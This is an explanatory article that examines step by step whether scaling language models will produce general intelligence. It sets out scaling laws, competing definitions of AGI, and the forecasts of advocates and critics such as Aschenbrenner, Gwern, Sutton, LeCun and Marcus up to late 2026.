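# Does scaling AI models lead to general intelligence? The assumptions behind extrapolating to larger successors

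## The argument from bigger models to general intelligence, step by step

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Since about 2020, developers have improved them in large part by scaling: building larger models, training them on more text, and using more computation for both training and answering. Many researchers and company heads expect further scaling to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, and later superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Others think scaling helps but something is missing. A third group doubts that a trend line can measure "general intelligence" at all.

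The expectation that larger models will lead to general intelligence depends on several separate claims, and people often present evidence for one of them as if it supported them all.

### Training, loss and scale

A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. The developer's software splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and feeds the network a stretch of it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Training repeats this prediction and adjustment over trillions of tokens.

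The loss is the average error in these predictions. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. At one half, the loss is 0.69. No model gets to zero on ordinary text, because nobody could predict every word another person will write.

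Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and problems whose solutions a program can check. They can also let the finished model use more computation on each answer, typically by writing out long intermediate reasoning. Doing more of any of this counts as scaling, although the loss on ordinary text measures only the first stage of training.

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak calculated that a model 100 times as large costs about 10,000 times as much to train, because a larger model needs proportionally more text to make good use of its size. Better algorithms reduce this cost, so forecasters often count effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, four times the hardware and a twofold efficiency gain make eight times the effective compute.

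A capability is what a model can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, such as translating a contract from Finnish in one attempt without a dictionary. The same model may succeed or fail depending on its harness, the software around it that supplies instructions, memory and tools. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Accuracy on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a widely used multiple-choice exam, rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, while human experts score roughly 90%. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Language models did most of the drafting, and the human researchers supplied the outlines, checked the citations and revised the text. The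 report reviews other people's work and adds no new measurements, so it is mainly useful here for showing what the two sides disagree about.

A successor model is a later model whose abilities someone predicts from those of earlier ones, as one might have tried to predict GPT-4's abilities from GPT-3's. When developers make a larger successor, they usually also change the training text, the later stages of training and the tools, so a trend across successors reflects all of these changes as well as scaling.

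### The six steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Resources and efficiency keep growing. Developers go on finding the money, chips, electricity and data for larger training runs, and algorithms go on getting more out of each unit of computation.
2. Loss keeps falling as the fitted law says. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates loss to computation, data or model size; this step says that it also holds for runs larger than any so far.
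3. Lower loss brings predictable gains on tasks.
4. Gains on many tests reflect one general ability.
5. That ability extends to unfamiliar tasks and ordinary work, up to human breadth.
6. Growth continues past human level to superintelligence.

AGI enters the argument at step 5. A reader can accept any of the early steps without having to accept the later ones, and the reason differs from step to step.

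In steps 1 and 2, money buys chips, but loss also depends on data. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. A developer with ten times the chips but no new text would be working outside the conditions under which researchers fitted the scaling law. Model-generated training text may fill the gap, but the RAND report leaves open whether it can do so fully.

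It is hard to infer better performance from falling loss (steps 2 and 3) because loss is an average over all kinds of text. A small drop might come from better guesses at the spelling of names or from better arithmetic, and we can't tell which from the average. Task success can also change very unevenly with accuracy. Barak gives the example of a model that is right 95% of the time, which is excellent for single questions but poor for a twenty-step conversation in which any slip throws off what follows. If the slips are independent, the chance of getting through all twenty steps without one is $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$, compared with $0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$ at 99% accuracy. So even a forecaster who knows the next model's exact loss needs a second rule to predict task performance from it, and has to justify that rule separately.

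The leap from test scores to a general ability (steps 3 and 4) resembles an earlier mistake about chess. As Barak recounts, early AI researchers assumed that a program able to win the world championship would have to be generally intelligent, since chess was hard for people like themselves. In 1970 one of them, Marvin Minsky, reportedly expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person by the end of the decade. The programs that eventually became champions could only play chess. Today's argument is stronger because it starts from improvement on many tests at once. But scores can rise together without a common ability behind them, for example if a model is trained for each test separately.

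Suppose that one ability does lie behind the scores. Benchmarks mostly consist of short, self-contained problems with known answers, and jobs rarely do. Barak compares a model to an employee, who would be little use if every morning were their first day at work, because the employer needs someone who remembers yesterday, last week and last year. A model could improve on every short problem without getting better at remembering past work, in which case step 4 would hold and step 5 would fail.

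Reaching human breadth also does not settle what happens afterwards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress from AGI to superintelligence as a rise in a hypothetical score, devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for expected performance over a very broad set of tasks. Two agents with similar scores below the maximum may be good at largely different things, according to the paper, so a rising score does not show which human abilities a system has surpassed and which it still lacks.

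A person who gives each step a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, should give steps 1 to 5 together a chance of $0.9^5\approx 0.59$, and all six about 0.53. At 80% each, the figures are 0.33 and 0.26. These inputs are invented, and the results apply only to this route to AGI, which could also come by another. In particular, an optimist can do without step 4, because developers might train a system for one kind of work after another until it covered most of what people do, with no single ability behind the result. But then nobody could infer from the system's test scores how it would handle work it hadn't been trained for.

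### Entailment, forecast or precondition

"Scaling implies AGI" can mean three different things, and objections to one often miss the others.

If the phrase is read as a logical entailment, it means that loss could not keep falling without AGI arriving. The nearest thing to an argument for this is that a perfect predictor of human text would have to continue a surgeon's notes as the surgeon would, and a half-finished proof as the mathematician would, so it would need whatever abilities went into writing them. Barak accepts something close to this. He writes that, in principle, a perfect predictor of the next word is also a perfect reinforcement learner, meaning a system that learns by reward which actions to take. But he doubts that scale alone gets a model close enough to perfection for that to matter. His doubt is enough to defeat the entailment, because every real training run is finite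 and leaves some loss, and a scaling law has no term for which abilities the model still lacks because of that loss.

Most people who extrapolate are forecasting AGI, not claiming that the trend entails it. They expect a long-running trend to continue for a while longer, and they think that will be enough to reach AGI. Such a forecast can be reasonable without being certain. How reasonable it is depends on how long the trend has lasted, how far the forecast goes beyond the data, and whether the measured quantity is the one that matters. Sarma and colleagues think that extrapolation has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields such as computer chips, but that it cannot foresee a plateau or a breakthrough. They also say that nobody has made clear how loss and benchmark scores relate to general intelligence. One surprising failure by a new model would refute a claim of entailment, but it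 would only make a forecast less likely, by an amount that depends on whether the next model fails in the same way.

The remaining interpretation is that scaling is necessary but not sufficient, which is what Barak concluded in 2022. He thought generally useful AI was achievable but would take more than scale. The unsolved problems he listed included long-term context, cheaper training, new sources of data, and keeping interactions on track over many steps.

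How far this differs from the claim that scaling is enough depends on what counts as scaling. For example, a method that lets a model handle a hundred times as much context could be classed as a new idea or as an efficiency gain. If every invention that saves computation counts towards effective compute, then almost any breakthrough can be classed as more scaling, and the claim that scaling is enough becomes very hard to refute. In the RAND report, the position that scaling is sufficient already allows for tool use, document retrieval and incremental changes to the architecture. Anyone who says that scaling is or isn't enough should therefore specify which changes would count as something new.

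### Three definitions of the destination

Step 5 also depends on what AGI means. Three definitions come up often enough to need exact statement.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work is included. OpenAI's newer statement, *Our principles*, still mentions AGI, but the company now puts less emphasis on it, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition that requires only performance "at or above" human level, which is easier to meet.

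*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. The scale rates systems on performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, the comparison is only with people fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. "Competent AGI" performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. The higher levels are "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman", which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises as better than all humans. A system can qualify without performing physical tasks,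 and its capabilities count even if it has not been deployed.

Morris and colleagues object that the charter's definition may miss abilities without a clear economic value, such as emotional intelligence. They also object that it seems to require deployment, which law or public opposition could block even if a system were technically able to do the work. They place OpenAI's threshold nearer to "Virtuoso" than to "Competent". They rated the chatbots of September 2023 as only "Emerging AGI", one level below "Competent", and acknowledged that unambiguous ratings would need a standard set of tasks that did not yet exist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google framework that builds on theirs, still finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

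For Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, an AGI matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built up over a century of human testing, and give ten abilities 10% each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
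- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues count a score of 100% as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories. OpenAI has since released newer models, so this uneven profile is more instructive than the totals. The theory behind the test predates the dispute over AI, but as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, someone still had to choose how to adapt the human tests, how to weight them and where to set the pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

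Suppose a model drafts contracts, keeps accounts, writes software and deals with customers better than the people who do this for a living, and that such work makes up more than half of what an economy pays for. Its developer runs it unsupervised in a harness that saves notes and feeds the relevant ones back at the start of each session. The network itself retains nothing between sessions, so without the harness it would start each one with only what it had at the end of training. Suppose also that it gets full marks on the nine abilities other than long-term memory storage.

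| Definition | Standard | The imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Passes |
| "Competent AGI", from Morris and colleagues | Matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks and can learn new skills | Passes if learning within a single session is enough |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Fails, with 90% |

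Hendrycks and colleagues discuss nearly the same case. They argue that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits it, and they regard long prompts and document search as workarounds that hide the defect. Someone who goes by the charter can reply that the workarounds are good enough. Both are right about the model but apply different tests to it.

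The verdicts are also easy to reverse. If the model had a lasting memory but no professional know-how, it would resemble a very capable educated adult who has never practised law or accounting. It would fail the charter's test but score 100% and count as an AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, who say explicitly that they do not measure specialised, economically valuable skills.

A forecast of "AGI" therefore means little until the forecaster defines the term. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are old by now, but changing the description of the goal moved the median by 69 years.

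### Whether the trend continues and whether it is enough

Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who use the same data and definition of general intelligence still reach very different conclusions. They trace the central disagreement to two easily confused questions. The first, which covers roughly steps 1 to 3 of the chain, is whether scaling laws will continue to deliver gains in capability at the largest scales. The second, which covers steps 4 and 5, is whether the resulting capabilities will be enough for general intelligence. The report treats the speed of progress beyond human level, step 6, as a separate dispute.

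The report separates the questions but then groups the answers into two camps, "continuation and sufficiency" and "plateau and insufficiency". That leaves out two other reasonable positions. One is that the scaling laws will continue to hold but the result will still fall short, because better text prediction never turns into competence at unfamiliar work. The other is that scaling would be enough if anyone could pay for it. Barak's 2022 estimate shows how that could happen. He assumed for the sake of argument that scale is all you need, put the training cost of GPT-3 at $5 million, and estimated that a model with $X$ trillion parameters would cost $100X^2$ times as much. A model with ten trillion parameters would then cost $50 billion, and one with a hundred trillion would cost $5 trillion, well past the $100 billion above which he thought a system might never get built. He used the hardware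 and prices of the time and left out later efficiency gains, so his figures are not a guide to present costs, but they show that step 1 can fail even if the later steps would have held.

According to the RAND report, people on both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so another record on a familiar test does little to decide between them. Sarma and colleagues would instead check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more do robustly better on reasoning unlike anything in their training, on questions of cause and effect, and on long problems with many steps. Such gains would greatly strengthen the case that scaling is sufficient, while brittle performance despite the extra computation would do the same for the case against it. They add that test designers do not yet know how to tell real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between training examples.

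## The view that continued scaling is enough

Most people who think scaling is enough expect developers to keep improving their methods, as they have so far, but deny that AGI requires a fundamental discovery. A stricter version of the view is that today's recipe would work unchanged, given enough computation, data and parameters. Reed and colleagues at DeepMind came close to this in 2022, when they wrote that an agent capable of a large number of tasks "can be obtained through scaling data, compute and model parameters". They added, however, that developers would have to keep broadening the range of training material. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes their sentence about scaling and argues against relying on a single ever-larger model.

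The two versions fail under different conditions. If a developer trained a model by the old method with a hundred times the computation and it was hardly better, that would be strong evidence against the strict version. Someone who held the looser version could still wait for engineers to find out what had gone wrong.

### The bitter lesson

The historical argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He argues that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, but research projects are short enough that researchers treat their hardware as fixed. They therefore build their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helps at first, but progress stalls, and eventually someone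 gets better results with a simpler method and far more computation.

His first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game, and they objected that people did not play by brute force. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, though the Go programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Deep learning later relied on even less built-in knowledge and much larger training sets.

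Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods that can keep making use of more computation, and he names search and learning as the two. He doesn't give a date for AGI or say how much computation would produce it. His history supports step 1 of the argument, that computation keeps getting cheaper, and the general idea behind steps 2 and 3, that more computation improves performance. It gives little support to step 4, because each winning program did only one kind of task.

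The history also supports the looser version of the view better than the strict one, since the winning method was different each time. Sutton ends the essay by asking for agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A language model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered, so both critics and admirers of language models can cite the essay.

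### What it takes to predict text

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen tried to explain why GPT-3 was so much better than its predecessor. He distinguished a strong hypothesis from a weak one. Under the strong hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training data. Under the weak hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind at the time, each component of intelligence can scale, but researchers still have to invent the components one by one.

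The argument for the strong hypothesis starts with what a model must learn to reduce its errors. Gwern measures error in bits per character, where guessing the next character at random gives an error of 8 bits. A network that has learned only how common each letter is gets down to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers this to 3 or 4, and learning which words often occur together lowers it to below 3. At around 2 bits, the network's sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines. People given the same task reach about 0.7.

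Gwern argues that the remaining gap in text prediction contains most of what we call understanding. A model that matches "she" to a woman's name, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", improves its predictions by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later that someone in the story is dead improves them by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. As the easy errors disappear, only errors like these are left to fix.

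For example, a set of lecture notes might prove that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$ and end with "so the first 137 odd numbers add up to 18,769". A model that spreads its probability evenly over all five-digit numbers gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 90,000, so its loss on the answer is $\ln 90{,}000 \approx 11.4$. If it uses the fact that such totals are always perfect squares, only 217 candidates remain and the loss falls to 5.4. If it also works out that the total must be odd, 108 remain and the loss is 4.7. To get close to zero, it has to apply the rule and multiply 137 by itself. Memorization helps little because few texts contain this sum. The notes don't show the working, so the model has to do an equivalent calculation.

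The example also shows how weak the signal is. If answers like this make up one token in a million, reducing the loss on them from 4.7 to zero lowers the average loss by less than five millionths.

A network could memorise the answers to sums instead of learning to add, and early in training memorising is easier. Gwern estimates that tens of thousands of memorised additions might fit in the space needed to encode addition itself. But internet-scale text contains far more sums than that, so memorising them eventually takes more space than encoding addition, and training then favours learning to add.

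This depends on both the training task and the data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge writes in *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) that next-token prediction rewards nearly every regularity that helps to predict the text, whereas labelling each word in the same text as a noun or a verb would reward very few of them. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) he lists conditions that scaling has to meet, including an objective that keeps rewarding closer approximations to the data, and data with almost endless structure that a model can still learn. The data needs that much structure because a larger model gains nothing once a smaller one has learned everything there is.

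Gwern had long been unable to refute the prediction argument, but it didn't convince him. It reminded him of theoretical algorithms that can solve every problem but need a computer larger than the universe. He thought that learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or that a network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning anything deeper. GPT-3 changed his mind. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, its loss fell as expected from the earlier curves, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

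The argument mainly supports steps 3 and 4. It gives a reason to expect that lower loss will bring new abilities and that some of them will be general, since one rule that helps with many texts takes up less room than many separate tricks. It assumes step 2 and gives no way to predict when a particular ability will arrive. Gwern projected that a thousand times GPT-3's computation would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24. When he asked what future models would learn as a result, he answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody who did.

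In 2020 he also wondered whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards much larger models that learned from video and images as well as text, combined with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks such as coding. In October 2025 he added a note that reads "Roughly, yes". His forecast was good, but it was a forecast of the looser version, since it included new kinds of training.

### Counting orders of magnitude

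Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates how far scaling will go in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Elsewhere in the chapter he says the same systems would be able to automate basically every job that people can do remotely, which is a higher bar.

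He counts orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute. Hardware and algorithms had each been adding about half an order of magnitude a year.

| Source of improvement | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027, as forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware used in training | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
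| Removal of practical limits | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to remote worker |

He infers that the second period will bring as large a jump in ability as the first. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, so he expects the next jump to lead to models that outperform experts. (Whether school grades are a sensible scale is a separate dispute.) The figure of 100,000 times more effective compute, or five orders of magnitude, also depends on the more ambitious hardware forecast. His best guess is that algorithms will contribute two orders of magnitude, which leaves three to come from hardware. He called three plausible and two, which would mean a tenth as much compute, very likely.

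The last row of the table refers to what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", meaning changes that let people use abilities a model already has, such as letting it write out its reasoning or giving it tools. His best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates models, which tested versions of GPT-4 built from the same underlying model on a set of multi-step tasks. The raw model completed 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and a version with further training, better tools and a better harness completed nearly 40%. None of that gain came from a larger initial training run. Aschenbrenner thought the remaining limits included a lack of long-term memory, weak computer use and an inability to think about a problem for long.

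He does not hold the strict version of this view. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and he estimated that a large public copy of the web contained only about 30 trillion once duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. Without something new, he wrote, "we'd plateau". He guessed that the laboratories would find a way round the problem, partly because they had overcome earlier obstacles and partly because people learn much more than models do from the same textbook.

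The forecast also covers a limited period. Aschenbrenner thought that spending could not keep growing at this rate much beyond the end of the decade, when a single cluster of chips might cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion. He also expected the gains from specialised chips and the easiest algorithmic improvements to be largely used up by then. He wrote that if the rapid growth did not produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI might be a long way off.

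The resource forecasts have held up fairly well. By mid-2025, investment, chip production and electricity use were growing at roughly the rates he had projected. Individual training runs varied more. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were a third to a half of an order of magnitude below his hardware projection, and xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an order of magnitude above it. He was also right that developers would soon get models to reason at length and operate computers. But the memory problem remained when Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

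His forecasts of ability are harder to grade. In June 2024 he also wrote, in a passage quoted in The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI’s Most Dangerous Secrets?*, that by 2025 or 2026 these machines would "outpace many college graduates", but he named no test. They clearly do so on examinations. Whether they do so in a job that requires remembering last month's work depends on the software built around the model.

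Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the trend into a single formula. According to his *Three Observations* (2025), the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources are mainly training computation, data and the computation spent on answers. If $I$ stands for intelligence and $R$ for resources, this means

$$I \approx a\log_{10} R + b,$$

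with $a$ and $b$ constant. Every tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount, $a$, so steady progress requires resources to grow exponentially. Altman thinks that investors will pay for this because the value of each further step rises even faster than its cost.

The formula describes strongly diminishing returns and is a reasonable approximation for loss. On the curve that Gwern used, each of three successive tenfold increases in computation beyond GPT-3 lowers the loss by a nearly equal amount, from 1.73 to 1.55, 1.39 and 1.24. But the scaling laws that Altman cites predict loss, and he applies the formula to intelligence without justifying the change. He also gives no unit of intelligence, so no one can check $a$. His formula therefore supports step 2, and his remarks about investment support step 1, but he assumes steps 3 and 4. He defines AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly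 complex problems "at human level, in many fields", which makes step 5 easier than OpenAI's charter does.

Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year. He cites a drop of about 150-fold in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Aschenbrenner gives a much smaller drop for the same two models, sixfold for input and fourfold for output, so Altman may have had the much cheaper GPT-4o mini in mind. These are all prices for using a model, and the cost of training a better one could change differently.

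### Predicted walls and later progress

Many people find the record of failed objections more persuasive than any formula. Aschenbrenner collects several. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would not be able to reason about physical interactions, and Aschenbrenner says GPT-4 did so easily a year later. The economist Bryan Caplan gave GPT-3.5 a D on his midterm exam and bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A before 2029, but GPT-4 got one within months.

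The most instructive case is MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. When it was published in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. Its designers wrote that relying only on larger budgets and parameter counts would be impractical, and that progress would probably need new algorithms. By mid-2022 the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. Aschenbrenner treats this as a straightforward defeat for the sceptics. But Minerva, the Google model that scored 50%, reached that score by answering each question 64 times and taking the most common answer. The designers were badly wrong about how soon progress would come, but at least partly right that it would take more than scaling.

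An older sceptical forecast raises the same difficulty. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, written after GPT-3, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be useful but not smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. He thought they would get better at producing text that looked like abstract reasoning, but that "little will come of it". His forecast now looks wrong about language models in general, given that GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics from Hendrycks and colleagues. But it remains untested for scaling alone, because developers trained GPT-5 extensively on problems with checkable answers, and nobody has published a model that is simply GPT-3 made thousands of times larger.

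The most recent reported limit to scaling dates from late 2024. An opinion piece summarised at the time by the trade site OODA Loop said that new, unreleased models were weaker than the scaling laws had led people to expect. It added that developers had begun to talk about three laws instead of one, covering the length of initial training, later training, and the computation spent on each answer. It said the first law "isn't really holding anymore".

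Scores kept rising after that, but the sceptics may have been right about the largest training runs. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best guess of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, was that no single training run had used more computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group stressed that it was extremely uncertain, because companies no longer publish such figures. If the guess is right, the gains after GPT-4.5 came from later training, longer reasoning and better algorithms.

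When one way of turning computation into ability slowed down, engineers found others, which supports the looser version of the view. But it also makes it harder to predict the next model's abilities from the size of its training run.

The record makes steps 2 and 3 more credible, and it is a good reason to doubt anyone who says a particular test is out of reach. But Aschenbrenner chose the examples, and he doesn't list enthusiasts' failed predictions, such as Minsky's forecast of 1970. Most of the supposed barriers that models overcame were also tests with known answers, so overcoming them provides little evidence about step 5.

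### Forecasts in late 2026

By early 2025, the heads of the laboratories had already shortened their forecasts. That January, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he was more confident than ever that powerful capabilities were two to three years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened his forecast from ten years to between three and five, and neither his forecast period nor Amodei's has ended.

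Aschenbrenner now expects AGI slightly later than he did before. His investor letter of 28 November 2026 puts it around 2027 to 2028, according to Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate*. Vesti.bg's *Изтекло писмо за ИИ* ("Leaked letter on AI") describes an 18-month window that opens in mid-2027. By its account, he now defines AGI as models that match or exceed human experts in economically important fields, and his forecast assumes no serious technical obstacles or regulatory brakes. He still holds the looser version of the view, since he expects progress to come from better algorithms as well as scaling and larger computing clusters.

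Others have become more confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how forecasters, including the AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, moved their predicted dates earlier after a METR report from inside Anthropic. Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and wants developers to pause until safety work catches up. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that the report mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace.

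These forecasts rely heavily on AI systems speeding up AI research, which played little part in Sutton's and Gwern's arguments. A forecast based on this speedup needs models to be good at AI research and depends less on how good they are at other work.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Some people think scaling has already produced AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made this claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They expected later generations to regard the leading models of that year as the first real examples of AGI, much as people now regard ENIAC, completed in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable.

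Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their case on the breadth of what chatbots could do. Earlier AI systems did the one task their developers had trained them for, while a chatbot could handle many subjects, tasks and languages, and could follow instructions for things its developers had never anticipated. They wanted to score general intelligence along several dimensions. They accepted that the models made many mistakes, but thought the important change, from narrow systems to general ones, had already happened.

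Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of chatbots only "Emerging AGI". The two groups agree on most of the facts but disagree about how well a system must perform before its breadth counts as general intelligence. In September 2026, OpenAI's statements about its newest model revived the dispute, this time over much stronger results on unfamiliar tasks.

If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, steps 1 to 5 held by 2023, judged by a low standard of performance. People who expected scaling to produce broad abilities would then have been right, but that wouldn't help anyone forecast when a model will do most people's jobs. A system can count as AGI in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense for years before it is reliable enough to do those jobs.

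## The view that scaling helps but something is missing

Nearly all critics of the scaling view accept that more computation helps, but they doubt that it will supply every ability a general intelligence needs. They disagree about how much is missing. Some want to add one or two new methods to today's models, while others would start again with a different kind of system.

### From a few new ideas to a different approach

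Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is closest to the scaling side. In December 2025 he said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspected that AGI would also take one or two more breakthroughs. In April 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he listed some unsolved problems: models do not keep learning from new experience, they lose track of information in long tasks, and they still make basic logical mistakes although they can solve hard mathematics problems.

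He still expects AGI soon. In Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he said AGI was two to three years away, meaning a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Earlier that year he had said three to five years, although The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about his past forecasts.

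As chief scientist of OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever did much to start the race to scale. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview, summarised in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) ("Is Ilya's new model coming?"), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that AI was now returning to research. He expected more data, parameters and computation to bring further progress, but not another leap like those of the past decade. His main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. By late August 2026 investors were hinting that SSI's first model was close, but the company had published no research, so outsiders could not judge whether he had solved this problem. He still wants plenty of computation, and Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion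 in SSI in July and promised it access to its newest chips.

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is a favourite text among advocates of scaling, so many of its admirers were surprised in September 2025 when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end. He objects that they learn to predict what a person would write, whereas an animal or a program trained by reinforcement learning acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, as general methods overtook hand-built knowledge in chess and Go.

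Yann LeCun has gone further, leaving Meta to found AMI, a company working on a different kind of system. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he considers large language models a dead end. In an interview clip covered by IT之家 on 30 November 2026 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("Yann LeCun: training AI on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence"), he said that nobody would ever get to human-level AI by training on text alone.

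Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks alone are not enough. He favours "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine a neural network with symbolic AI (explicit rules and programs written by people). In an interview published on 7 November 2026, he said that companies have been building such hybrids since late 2023 while letting the public believe that they only make their models bigger. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) ("The big lie of AI") discusses the interview.

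The hybrids he means are models in a harness. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant, which ran to more than 500,000 lines. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. A working product needs a lot of ordinary software, but the line count doesn't show which part does the thinking. The rules in the symbolic "expert systems" of the 1980s contained a specialist's knowledge, whereas in a modern agent, as the Infobae column explains, that knowledge comes from the model, and the harness handles permissions, tools and memory.

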